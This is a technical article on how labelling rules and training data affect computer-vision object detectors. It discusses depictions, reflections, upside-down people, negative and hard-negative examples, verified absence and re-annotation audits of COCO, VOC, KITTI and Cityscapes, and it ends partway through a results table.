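Users of Open Images have to decide what to do with depictions, which the dataset's *Subset with Bounding Boxes* defines as objects such as cartoons and drawings that are not real physical instances. Depictions make up 5.45% of the training boxes across all classes. The user can keep a poster's "person" box, delete it so that the poster becomes background, or ignore the region. In a quality check by Kuznetsova and colleagues, annotators had marked 92% of depictions as such, so some would remain as ordinary objects after filtering.

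Written rules don't guarantee consistent labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows examples where annotators labelled reflections on cars and figures on posters as distant groups of people. The examples appear to come from EuroCity Persons, whose rules put reflections and figures on posters in a separate class.

Reflections are also hard to learn from labels alone, because the pixels inside the box can look exactly like a person. *Detecting Reflections by Combining Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) found that Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, still confused reflections with real objects after further training on labelled reflections. The paper attributes this to the two-stage design, which classifies each region with little of its surroundings and may therefore leave out the mirror's frame.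 A network that classified every pixel using the wider scene was better at telling reflections from real objects, and combining the two networks greatly reduced the false positives.

This study covered only mirrors and used detectors that are now old. The labels in *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, would allow a more precise test. Its annotators outlined the reflective surfaces, labelled real and reflected objects separately, and recorded which reflection belonged to which object.

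### Upright people and image flips

Under VOC's guidelines, upside-down people get an ordinary "person" box with the viewpoint marked as "unspecified". But a detector also needs examples of upside-down people to learn from, and there are probably few, because most photographs show people upright.

Pedestrian datasets reduce the variety further. For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues divided people into pedestrians (83%), riders (10%), sitting people (5%) and a few in unusual postures, such as stretching. They trained their detectors to find only pedestrians and did not use the other groups as background examples. The training labels therefore neither raised nor lowered the "pedestrian" score of someone sitting on the pavement.

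EuroCity Persons has boxes for people who are sitting or lying down, but its standard evaluation treats them as ignored regions, so a detector could miss everyone lying in the road without changing its published miss rate.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it can recognise a shape on the left about as well as on the right. It doesn't apply rotated copies of those filters, so it has to learn other orientations from examples. Training software can create such examples by altering the training images. Girshick flipped half of Fast R-CNN's training images left to right and made no other changes. The long-standing defaults in Ultralytics' software also flip half the images left to right, but don't rotate any or flip any upside down.

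Flipping training images only left to right makes sense for ordinary photographs, because a mirrored street still looks like a street, but it leaves upside-down people rare. Kuznetsova and colleagues counted 257,253 labelled people in COCO. If one in a thousand were upside down, a detector would train on about 257 of them in each epoch. Flipping half the images upside down would raise that to about 128,600 and halve the number of upright people.

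Such flips also turn the room upside down, so they prepare a detector for a camera mounted the wrong way up better than for an acrobat in an upright gym. Some datasets contain rotated photographs by accident. The Open Images files record how far each photograph has to be turned to match the orientation its owner intended, and software that doesn't apply this rotation may train on people turned sideways.

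### Tests with a hat and with climbers

Kudelski Security's *Fooling Neural Networks with Rotation* (2020) tested five image classifiers on a photograph of a cowboy hat, then on the same photograph turned on its side and upside down.

| Network | Upright | On its side | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | cowboy hat, 0.75 | holster, 0.39 | buckle, 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | cowboy hat, 0.73 | holster, 0.48 | loafer, 0.42 |
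| AlexNet | cowboy hat, 0.69 | cowboy hat, 0.44 | cowboy hat, 0.48 |
| DenseNet | cowboy hat, 0.53 | holster, 0.64 | holster, 0.76 |
| Inception | cowboy hat, 1.00 | breastplate, 0.43 | clog, 0.30 |

All five networks recognised the upright hat, but only AlexNet recognised it in the other two positions. Most of the wrong answers had fairly low scores, but DenseNet gave "holster" a higher score for the upside-down hat than it gave "hat" for the upright one. Any threshold that removed this error would also have removed the correct answer. The example uses one photograph of one object and old networks, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

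The blog post *Deep Learning meets the "odd human" dataset* (2021) describes tests on photographs and video of competition climbers. A MobileNet model labelled one climber "boat" and another "airplane", although it labelled many others correctly. Two pose-estimation systems rarely found the climbers in the video while they were on the wall, but did better when the climbers touched the ground.

The author suggests that the training images show people standing, sitting or lying down but never hanging from a wall, and notes that the brightly coloured shapes on the wall may also be a cause. The climber's pose and background both change on reaching the ground, so we can't separate their effects using the video. A better test of orientation would be to paste the same cut-out climber onto a plain background, first as photographed and then rotated.

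### The upside-down hand

An upside-down hand combines a partial body with an unusual orientation. If the desk photograph were rotated by 180 degrees, the hand would enter from the top with its fingers pointing down. It would keep whatever label it had, because none of the labelling rules depends on orientation.

Whether a "person" box on this hand is an error therefore depends on the dataset's labelling rules. Under VOC's rules it is correct. Under Open Images' rules it is a false positive if the hand is labelled only "human hand", and under UT Austin's it is either a false positive or ignored. In COCO it depends on whether the workers happened to label the hand as a person. A box labelled "banana", which is also a COCO class, would be wrong under all of them.

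The labeling rules also affect whether a detector still reports a person after the photograph is rotated. Suppose one detector was trained on labels that always counted lone hands as people, and it gives the original hand a "person" logit of 3, or a score of 0.95. Another was trained on mixed labels and gives the hand a logit of 0, or a score of 0.5. If rotating the photograph lowers both logits by 2, the scores drop to 0.73 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.25, only the first detector still reports a person. If the second also gives "banana" a score of 0.3, the user will see only a banana box.

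The size of the drop is an assumption, and the drop may be smaller for hands than for whole bodies. When someone stands with their arms at their sides, their fingers point down, so training images contain many hands pointing down. A hand entering from the top of the frame, with no body visible above it, is probably much rarer.

### The hand and the thermometer

Hands can also affect the label of the object they hold. In April 2020, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported a test of Google's Vision service, an image classifier. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

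A second comparison was better controlled than one between two different pictures, which can differ in many ways besides skin colour. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that the classifier labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", but labelled it "tool" after AlgorithmWatch put a light overlay on the skin. The thermometer and the grip were identical, so the change in the hand's appearance must have changed the label. The overlay may also have altered the contrast between the hand and the thermometer, so it is harder to tell exactly what the classifier responded to.

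Google apologised and called the result unacceptable. It said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. That finding doesn't rule out a higher error rate for dark skin, which only a test on many matched pictures could measure. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training images, racist labelling and the design of the models as possible causes, and says nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

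Google responded by showing "gun" only when the classifier was highly certain. Like the block on "gorilla", this changes what users see without correcting the scores. A detector could have the same weakness, because a rectangular box around a hand-held object nearly always includes some of the fingers.

### Local parts and whole shape

In 2024, Kim, a contributor to the conservation technology forum WILDLABS, described how the large version of YOLOv6, with about 59 million parameters, had detected streaks of rain and spider web as people. According to Kim, the model had learned to recognise a person as a roughly vertical thing with a lump on top and often something sticking out at an angle, so a slanting streak passed for an arm. Kim's example had a fairly low score, but Kim had seen other false detections with very high scores, even from good models.

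Kim had looked through many false positives, but the explanation is still an interpretation of pictures. Removing the streak from the image and running the detector again would test it. If the "person" score stayed the same, the streak was not acting as an arm.

A reply on the forum linked the observation to a 2018 study in PLOS Computational Biology, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The study found that image classifiers used surface texture more than people do. They could use some local shape features, such as the angles between nearby edges, but were not sensitive to how these were arranged. They also didn't seem to distinguish an object's outline from other edges. A detector with that weakness could easily treat a streak beside a post as part of a body.

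The networks in that study were AlexNet and VGG-19, from 2012 and 2014, and they classified whole images. The forum poster asked how modern YOLO models would perform in similar experiments. The 2025 error analysis by Yan and colleagues suggests that a more recent detector can still mistake a single body part for a person, but it doesn't show that the detector ignores the arrangement of parts when a whole body is visible.

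Labels can also cause this behaviour without any weakness in the network. VOC's rules require a detector to recognise a person from a face or a foot alone. In CityPersons, fewer than 30% of pedestrians are fully visible, so a detector that needed the whole outline would miss most of them. Detectors can therefore reduce their training loss by relying on body parts, which may also lead to false detections on hands and streaks.

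An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by cutting pictures of people into head, torso, arms and legs and rearranging the pieces. A detector that uses both the parts and their arrangement should give the rearranged bodies clearly lower scores than intact ones, while one that uses only the parts should give both about the same scores.

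## Training with negative examples

If a detector labels monkeys or lone hands as people, its developer can train it on examples of what to reject. The four common ways to do this differ in how much labelling they need and what the detector learns.

| Negative example | Labelling work | What the detector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Empty background image | confirm that the image has no listed object | ordinary scenes score low for every class |
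| Hard negative | check the detector's own false detections | the regions that fool it now should score low |
| Confusable object trained as background | choose similar categories and remove images with listed objects | monkeys score low for "person", and other unlisted animals may too |
| New class, such as "ape" | box every ape in every training image | apes score low for "person" and high for "ape" |

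The new class needs the most work. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports an average of 7.4 seconds to draw a box by clicking on an object's four outermost points, so boxing 2,000 apes would take about four hours. Annotators also have to find the apes in the dataset's existing images, because apes left without a box would lower the "ape" score. At two seconds per image, searching COCO's training set would take about 66 hours.

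### Empty scenes

Ultralytics' *Tips for Best YOLOv5 Training Results* recommends that up to 10% of the training images be background images, which contain none of the objects the detector is trained to find, and says they make up about 1% of COCO. In the forum thread *What is the recommended ratio of background images*, a user with 800 labelled images had seen conflicting recommendations of 10% and 50%. The respondent suggested starting at about 5%, adding more if false alarms continued, and treating missed detections as a sign that there were too many background images.

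The content of negative images probably matters more than their number. Ordinary training images are already mostly background, so another photograph of an empty street adds little new, but one from the camera's location can include a post or a shadow that the detector has never seen.

In another forum thread, *YOLO hand gesture model*, a user had trained several YOLO models without such images to recognise four hand gestures for controlling a robot. Precision and recall were about 0.99 on the validation images, but in real use the models sometimes reported gestures in background scenes. People who replied recommended adding images of arms without gestures, partial hands, tools and the robot's workspace. If nearly every hand in the training set makes one of the four gestures, a model can score well by treating anything that looks like a hand as a gesture. Training on the suggested images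 would penalise this, though the thread ends before the user has tried them.

### Hard negatives

Hard-negative mining finds useful negative examples by letting the detector make mistakes:

1. Train the detector on the labelled images.
2. Run it on images that are known to contain no people.
3. Add every region that it boxes as "person" to the training set as background.
4. Train it again, and repeat until few new errors appear.

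*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) traces the idea of using hard negative examples to Sung and Poggio, who used it to select training examples. Early object detectors, including pedestrian detectors, often used a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it. A tree trunk that the detector scored as a person could therefore move the boundary, while thousands of patches of sky would not, because they lie too far from it.

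Later methods search for hard examples during training. Online hard example mining, introduced for Fast R-CNN in 2016, trains only on the candidate regions with the highest loss. RetinaNet's focal loss serves the same purpose. Both methods can use only what the training images contain, so neither helps a detector reject monkeys if no training image shows one.

People still use the older loop when they know that a set of images contains no true examples. *Continuous quantification of viral plaque dynamics using ultra-large-area label-free imaging* (2026) describes a model that finds areas of virus damage in cell cultures. Any detection in an uninfected culture had to be false, so nobody needed to check it. The researchers repeated the loop four times, until the model made no new errors in the uninfected cultures. They kept separate cultures for testing. A camera in a locked, empty building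 could provide negative examples for "person" in the same way.

Hard negatives can also be words. SAM 3 is a model that finds and outlines whatever a short phrase names. *SAM 3* (2025) describes training the model on images paired with phrases for absent objects that an earlier version had wrongly detected. For example, a photograph of a gorilla could be paired with "person". Using more of these phrases per image improved every metric in the paper's comparison.

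Finding hard negatives automatically is riskier. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) treated a detection as false if it scored at least 0.8 but had no matching detection in the neighbouring video frames. They reasoned that a real pedestrian would usually stay detected from one frame to the next.

Researchers checked 328 of the supposed pedestrian negatives by hand. Of these, 244 were truly negative and 21 were ambiguous, so the other 63, or 19%, were apparently real pedestrians. Training on the mined frames still lowered the miss rate of Faster R-CNN from 23.83% to 18.78%, compared with 22.4% when they trained the detector for longer without those frames. For SDS-RCNN, a stronger pedestrian detector, the mined negatives removed false detections but also lowered recall.

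Flicker is also a poor way to tell monkeys from people, because the method accepts a detection that lasts for several frames as a real person and uses it as a label. A monkey that looks like a person in every frame would enter the training set labeled as a person.

### Verified absence

An image without a "person" box is a reliable negative example only if someone has looked for people in it. Annotators can't check every class in every image of a large dataset, so some datasets record which classes have been confirmed absent from each image.

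For Open Images, classifiers first proposed labels for each image, and human annotators then confirmed or rejected them. A confirmed label means the class is present, a rejected label means it is absent, and the status of any unchecked class is unknown. The annotators checked proposals with both high and low scores. When a classifier was confident that an image contained a person and the annotator found none, the rejected label became a human-verified hard negative.

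Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) gave each class in their LVIS dataset a positive set of images, in which annotators tried to outline every example, and a negative set, in which no example appears. To build the negative set, they showed randomly chosen images to up to five annotators and rejected an image if any of them saw the class. If each of five annotators independently had a 20% chance of overlooking a small figure, all five would overlook it about 0.03% of the time.

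The negative set for each class contains about 1% of the dataset's images. If a detector reports a class on an image outside that class's positive and negative sets, the evaluation ignores the detection, because nobody knows whether it is correct.

*TAPe+ML v3.5* (2026) uses outlines from LVIS as positive examples but takes its negative examples from a version of COCO that assigns every part of the image to a category. In LVIS, an area without an outline may contain a real object that nobody labelled, so it is not a reliable negative example.

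LVIS uses COCO's images, and COCO's annotators labelled any people in them. Combining the two sets of labels would give a developer a few gorillas that are safe to train as "not a person", along with boxes for any zoo visitors beside them. LVIS's gorilla outlines aren't enough on their own, because the same photograph may also contain people.

### Similar objects trained as background

In the 2025 study that found listed objects in supposedly unknown test images, Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce false detections by training on objects that resemble the listed classes. They started with finished YOLOv10 models and proceeded in four steps:

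1. For each listed class, they chose similar categories that were not on the list, using suggestions from a language model. Classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs, could share the same categories.
2. They took images of these categories from Caltech 256, a dataset of photographs that mostly show one object.
3. They ran the open-vocabulary detector YOLOE on the images with the listed class names as prompts, and discarded any image in which it found a listed object with a confidence of at least 0.25. They used about 2,000 of the remaining images.
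4. They trained each model for another 20 epochs on its original training set and the new images, treating everything in the new images as background.

The classification loss for this further training, or fine-tuning, is

L = L_train + λL_prox

L_train is the usual loss on the original images. L_prox is the loss on the new images, where the target is background everywhere, and λ sets the weight given to these images.

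The third step discards any photograph of a monkey that YOLOE mistakes for a person, as happens with the test images. These photographs are among the most useful negatives, and a person could recover them by checking the rejected images.

Wu and colleagues then ran the models on their two test sets of similar and dissimilar objects, whose categories did not appear in the new training images. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the models made these numbers of false detections:

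| Original training set | Test images | Original model | With a filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | similar | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K | dissimilar | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Pascal VOC | similar | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Pascal VOC | dissimilar | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

The study's main figure for BDD100K, a 91% reduction in false detections from 1,367 to 127, combines fine-tuning with a filter that rejects a detection if its internal features differ too much from those of known objects. Fine-tuning alone left 218 false detections, a reduction of 84%. For VOC, the reduction was 67% with fine-tuning alone and 86% with both. The filter also rejects about 5% of detections on ordinary test images.

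Fine-tuning lowered AP on BDD100K by about one point from about 26, a relative drop of roughly 4%.

The method also worked on other detector designs, though not equally well. With Faster R-CNN, false detections on similar objects fell by 85% for BDD100K and 44% for VOC. With the transformer detector RT-DETR, they fell by 69% and 58%, respectively. Wu and colleagues gave the new images ten times the usual weight when training Faster R-CNN.

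Maps of the image areas that most influenced YOLOv10 suggest why similar objects taught the models to ignore dissimilar ones. Many of its false "bird" boxes depended on green leaves in the background, which often surround birds in the training photographs. An image with leaves but no bird teaches the model that leaves are not enough to identify a bird, whatever else the image shows. After fine-tuning, the maps for correctly detected objects also concentrated more on the objects themselves.

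The choice of negative examples involves a trade-off between reducing false detections and preserving AP. In a separate comparison on BDD100K, the original model made 770 false detections on similar objects. Training on the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the listed classes reduced this to 143 but lowered AP by 1.7 points. Training on more distant categories reduced it to 226 and lowered AP by 1.1 points.

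These counts use the same threshold before and after fine-tuning, so part of the drop may only reflect lower scores. The mean confidence of false detections on similar objects fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and a higher threshold on the original model would also have removed some of them. The small change in AP suggests that fine-tuning did more than lower every score. A stricter comparison would set each model's threshold to give the same recall for people, then count the false detections.

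### One hundred monkey photographs

The most direct evidence on primates comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Wu and colleagues collected about 1,000 images each of monkeys, horses and cattle. They fine-tuned a BDD100K model on 100 images of one kind of animal at a time and tested it on the other 900. False detections fell by more than 70% for each animal. For horses, "pedestrian" boxes fell from over 1,000 to about 300.

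In further tests with horses, 64 training images reduced false detections by more than 60%, and 200 reduced them by more than 80%. Adding more images brought little further improvement. A developer whose camera confuses monkeys with people could therefore greatly reduce these errors with a few hundred photographs, without drawing any boxes.

Some errors remained, however. "Pedestrian" detections fell almost to zero on the 100 training images but levelled off after about 15 epochs on the other 900. The model had partly learned the training photographs instead of monkeys in general, so a test on those same photographs would make the remedy look nearly perfect.

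### Background or a new class

Suppose a developer has 2,000 photographs of apes and can either leave the apes unboxed or box them as "ape". In RetinaNet, which scores every class separately, the target for "person" is zero in both cases. Boxing the apes also trains the network to give these regions a high "ape" score, which encourages it to learn features that distinguish apes from people.

The choice between labeling apes as background and listing them as a class matters more in Faster R-CNN. Its first stage gives each region a single score for whether it contains any listed object, so training apes as background teaches it to reject regions with a face and two arms. Some people may then never reach the second stage. If "ape" is a listed class, the first stage can keep both apes and people, and the second stage separates them. This follows from the detector's design, but measuring the size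 of the difference would require a direct comparison on apes.

The two options also differ in what users see. A detector with an ape class shows that an ape is there, while one trained to treat apes as background outputs nothing for them. MegaDetector appears to use both options. It has a class for animals, which biologists want to know about. Version 5 added training images of bait stations, traps and lures, which have no class and which biologists don't need to detect.

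A named class is less practical for objects that nobody can list in advance, and background is a poor label for an obstacle that a car should avoid. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore added one class for all unexpected objects. They used ChatGPT to list 90 objects that would be unusual on a street, and an image generator to paint them into real street scenes, either on the road or in place of a car or another labelled object. They then used Grounding DINO to correct the objects' bounding boxes.

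A detector trained on the altered images found 474 of the 557 real obstacles in photographs from the RoadObstacle test set. A detector trained without the extra class found 142, even though its boxes counted under any class name. The new detector also produced more false boxes, 471 instead of 144, so precision was about 50% for both. On RoadAnomaly, which has more varied scenes, the new detector found slightly fewer objects, 419 instead of 445, but produced 1,222 false boxes instead of 6,772.

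In another comparison, the mean AP for ordinary classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8. AP fell by 0.9 points for "pedestrian" and by 3.5 for "bicycle", partly because the generator had painted over some of the labelled bicycles. Using a quarter of the altered images gave most of the benefit and lowered the mean by 0.4 points. The smaller share looks like the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to preserve person detection.

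These results measure whether the detector finds an obstacle, not how often it previously labelled obstacles "pedestrian". They are therefore stronger evidence that a general "unexpected object" class helps cars detect obstacles than that it stops detectors from mistaking apes for people.

### Checking detections with a second model

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and use another model to check its boxes. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) does this with SAM 3. If the detector reports a cow, the method gives SAM 3 the same image and the word "cow". It keeps the detection if SAM 3 finds a cow in roughly the same place (an IoU of at least 0.2) with a high enough score. Otherwise, it marks the object as unknown.

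The method needs no new labels or training. When the score threshold was set to accept 95% of detections on ordinary images, the method wrongly accepted 6.56% of detections of unknown objects from COCO when used with a detector trained on VOC, and 4.55% with one trained on BDD100K. The best earlier method that also needed no training accepted about 26% in both cases.

That test keeps listed and unknown objects in separate images. On COCO images that contained both, the new method wrongly accepted 16.19%, which is probably closer to what a user would see.

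SAM 3 rejected 5% of the detections on ordinary VOC images. Most of these were mistakes by the detector, such as a wrong class name or a box with no object. SAM 3 failed to confirm a real object in only 0.27% of cases, such as an armchair that it did not accept as a "chair". It also accepted a pineapple as a "potted plant", so it can make the same mistakes as the detector. A separate test is needed to find out whether it would accept a gorilla as a "person".

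The check works less well in the conditions where many wildlife cameras operate. It wrongly accepted 3.72% of large unknown objects but 21.74% of small ones, and made more errors in poor light. It also takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. That is fast enough for sorting stored photographs, but the check may be too demanding for a battery-powered camera. Like other filters, it cannot recover a person the detector missed.

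### Effects on real people

The most serious objection to negative examples is that they may make a detector miss people who look unusual. Suppose a network cannot distinguish 900 boxed people from 100 monkeys labeled as background. If every example counts equally, the *k*/*n* rule gives all of them a best "person" score of 0.9. If each monkey counts ten times, the best score falls to 900 / (900 + 1,000), or 0.47. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then reject the people along with the monkeys. Extra weight helps only if the network learns features that separate the two.

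The published averages are reassuring but could hide such a loss. Wu and colleagues checked small and heavily hidden objects separately and found little change, but the original model had an AP of only 2.8 on small objects and 6.6 on heavily hidden ones, so, as they note, it had little accuracy to lose. The 0.9-point loss for "pedestrian" in street scenes is also an average over all pedestrians.

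People whom the network already separates poorly from the negative examples face the greatest risk of being missed. They could include climbers, people lying down and people partly hidden by leaves. Anyone who adds apes as negative examples should compare recall by skin tone before and after training. If recall falls for one group, the training set needs more boxed photographs of people from that group, ideally in the same settings as the apes.

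Unlabelled people among the negatives cause a related problem. If 5% of 2,000 zoo photographs include a visitor nobody noticed, the detector is trained to treat 100 people as background. That is few compared with the 257,253 people in COCO, but many of them will be behind glass or at the edge of the picture, where people are hardest to detect. Jin and colleagues warn that online hard example mining can make the problem worse, because it favours examples with a high loss, and an unlabelled person has a high loss.

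Ilyas and colleagues saw the effect with cars. The image generator sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of the unusual object they had requested, and 1,307 of these cars would have received the label for unexpected objects. Restoring the correct labels raised AP for "car" from 51.0 to 54.7.

Deleting every zoo photograph that contains a visitor is safe, but it discards useful training examples. A photograph with a boxed visitor and an unboxed monkey shows a person and a non-person in the same light and against the same background, so the network cannot use the setting to tell them apart.

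### The next unknown object

Negative examples can include only some of the objects a detector will encounter. *Breakout-picker* (2026), which looks for damage in images of borehole walls, reports that hard negatives reduced false detections with little change in true detections. But all of its negatives came from one dataset, and the paper warns that they are not varied enough to prevent every error.

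Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to new objects. Wu and colleagues tested on two sets of images that shared no categories with their negative examples, and false detections decreased on both. When Ilyas and colleagues removed from training the 20 painted objects that also appeared in their tests, one detector's AP fell by at most 1.5 points. Another detector lost 3.6 points on one test set, but it lost 4.1 when they removed 20 unrelated objects instead. The variety of negative examples therefore seems to matter more than whether they include the exact objects in the test.

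Even with fine-tuning and the filter, the VOC model labelled a monkey on grass "bird" and a sculpture of a bear in clothes "person". The grass probably caused the first error, and the upright, clothed shape the second. Developers should therefore expect to repeat the process, collecting new false detections after each release and keeping some of them out of training for the next test.

### Precision at a site with many monkeys

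How much a small improvement matters depends on what passes the camera. A camera in a reserve might take 50 pictures of people and 2,000 of monkeys in a month. Each picture shows either one person or at least one monkey, and rangers receive an alert when the detector reports a person.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for people | 90% | 89% |
| False alarms on monkey pictures | 5% | 1% |
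| Correct alerts | 45 | 44.5 |
| False alerts | 100 | 20 |
| Precision | 31% | 69% |

Before retraining, the detector correctly classifies 95% of the monkey pictures, yet more than two thirds of its alerts are false. Retraining reduces the alerts from 145 to about 65, but the detector then misses one more person every two months. Rangers who had begun to ignore the alerts might well accept that trade-off.

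At a city zoo with 2,000 pictures of people and 50 of monkeys, precision is already 99.9% before retraining. After the same change, the detector would miss 20 more people a month and raise two fewer false alerts.

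## Auditing a training set

Before collecting negative examples, a developer has to know what the training set already contains. A label audit checks whether the boxes and class names in the existing images are right, while a coverage audit identifies which confusable objects, body parts and positions are missing from the images.

| Training images | Result of a label audit | Result of a coverage audit |
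|---|---|---|
| A zoo visitor without a box | missing box | visitors present, trained as background |
| A gorilla boxed as "person" | wrong class name | gorillas present, trained as people |
| A gorilla without a box | no error, if the class list has no apes | gorillas present, trained as background |
| No gorillas | no error | gorillas absent |
| Only upright people | no error | upside-down people absent |

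Even a perfect label audit covers only the images in the training set. If none of them shows a gorilla, correcting the boxes on people may change the "person" score the detector gives a gorilla, but the labels still do not determine that score.

### Re-annotating four datasets

Penquitt and colleagues carried out a very large label audit of COCO, Pascal VOC and two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. Instead of checking the old boxes, they had most of the images labelled again from scratch and compared the results. The work took 5,000 paid hours and had four stages:

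1. Three annotators in turn searched each image for one class at a time and put a point on every object that might belong to it. Each saw the earlier points and added missing ones.
2. One annotator drew a box around each marked object, and another checked it.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box, or answered "can't solve". The screen suggested the class from the first stage.
4. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and unclear objects received more votes.

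The votes form a soft label, which gives each class a probability instead of naming just one. If 6 of 11 annotators call a lone hand a person and 5 answer "can't solve", the hand's soft label is 0.55 for "person". Ordinary labeling would either mark the hand as a person or leave it out, without recording the disagreement.

If a detector trains directly on soft labels, the binary loss is lowest when the hand's "person" score matches its soft label, 0.55. The benefit was small in practice. Soft labels generally brought RT-DETR's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy, but results for YOLOv8 were mixed.

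Suggesting a class can bias the votes, because annotators tend to accept a reasonable suggestion. To measure this, Penquitt and colleagues had annotators label a sample of objects without suggestions, which took about twice as long. For COCO's kitchen objects, the suggested class received 90% of the votes when annotators saw the suggestion and 73% when they did not. For people, the figures were almost equal, at 87.6% and 88.3%. The study partly corrected the bias where it was large.

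An object stays in the final labels only if one listed class gets more than half of the votes. On COCO, this rule excluded about 4,600 of 56,067 boxes. A gorilla that someone had marked as a possible person would probably be among them, since "can't solve" is the right answer for an object outside the class list. The rejected boxes could be a good place to look for objects that people find confusing.

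### Missing boxes and wrong names

An object counted as missing from the old labels if its new box had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every old box. If the highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5, the old box counted as misplaced. The old class counted as wrong if the two boxes had an IoU above 0.7 but different class names. The stricter counts, shown in brackets in the table, include only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had at least 80% of the votes.

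| Dataset | Old boxes | New boxes | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 16,219 (2,685) | 7,736 (3,497) | 254 (98) |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 22,710 (961) | 7,167 (2,174) | 1,026 (479) |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5,249 (2,229) | 2,385 (1,318) | 85 (56) |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 3,654 (761) | 2,210 (1,290) | 52 (25) |

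Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main source of label errors. That is true of the full counts, but most of the missing objects are small or hard to identify. Among large, clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

Wrong names are rare in all four datasets, though the count probably misses some. A wrong name is counted only where an old and a new box fit each other closely and most annotators disagree with the old name. When an expert checked 200 of COCO's old labels directly, six (3%) were certainly wrong, compared with 0.7% in the table. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 1% to 6%.

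The number of labelled people rose in every dataset:

| Dataset and class | Old boxes | New boxes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation), person | 11,004 | 16,667 | 51% |
| Pascal VOC, person | 10,129 | 11,473 | 13% |
| Cityscapes (validation), person | 3,419 | 3,559 | 4% |
| KITTI, pedestrian | 4,487 | 7,381 | 64% |
| KITTI, person sitting | 222 | 1,030 | 364% |

The original annotators left some of these people without individual boxes on purpose. COCO's annotators could put one box around a whole crowd, while the new annotators boxed each person separately. KITTI has "don't care" regions, where its annotators labelled nothing. Excluding those regions reduces KITTI's missing boxes, across all classes, from 22,710 to 6,650. The large increase for sitting people is still notable, because a detector trained on the old labels had only 222 examples of that class.

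The new labels are not complete either. Experts searched 600 COCO images and found that the old labels missed 13.1% of the objects and the new ones 6.1%. They also reviewed 3,057 old boxes that matched no new box, and accepted two thirds of them as real objects. Adding most of these back reduced the share of missing objects to 3.6%.

The 13.1% figure is hard to reconcile with 16,219 missing boxes, which would be almost a third of the new total. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels have 10.3, so crowds may have been counted differently in the two. The 13.1% figure is probably the better guide to how often COCO's annotators overlooked something.

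Repeating this work for every class in COCO's training set would take a lot of labor, but repeating it for a single class is feasible. Annotators needed 2.5 seconds on average to search a COCO image for one class. Searching 118,287 images for people three times would take about 250 hours, or somewhat more because people are common. Drawing and checking the boxes would take additional time.

### How new labels change scores

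Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors against the old and new labels, using only objects with at least 80% agreement. Three of them, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT, are open-vocabulary detectors that were not trained specifically on KITTI. The other three had been trained on each dataset's old labels.

| Detector | COCO, old | COCO, new | KITTI, old | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
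| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

(All values are AP.)

On COCO, every score fell, mostly because the new labels include small objects that the detectors miss. Only two pairs of adjacent detectors swapped places in the ranking. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable overall, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first and RT-DETR lost 51 points.

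The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned its labelling rules as well as its objects. Retraining them on the new labels raised their AP on the new test labels by 28 to 34 points and lowered it on the old ones by 36 to 44. On Pascal VOC, where the two sets of labels are much closer, retraining raised AP on the new labels by 0.3 to 1.8 points and changed it on the old ones by −2.7 to +0.1. A detector's score on either set of labels therefore partly measures how well it has learned that set's rules.

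An earlier study had already found that careful relabelling can lower scores. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022), described how trained annotators relabelled five classes in about 80,000 COCO images and five in 5,000 Open Images photographs. The number of boxes rose by 44% and 47%. They then trained and tested several detectors on each combination of old and new labels. These are the AP values for Faster R-CNN:

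| Training labels | Test labels | COCO, five classes | COCO, person | Open Images, five classes | Open Images, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 35.2 | 51.6 | 38.7 | 17.6 |
| new | old | 33.8 | 51.5 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| old | new | 30.9 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| new | new | 32.7 | 42.4 | 46.5 | 45.9 |

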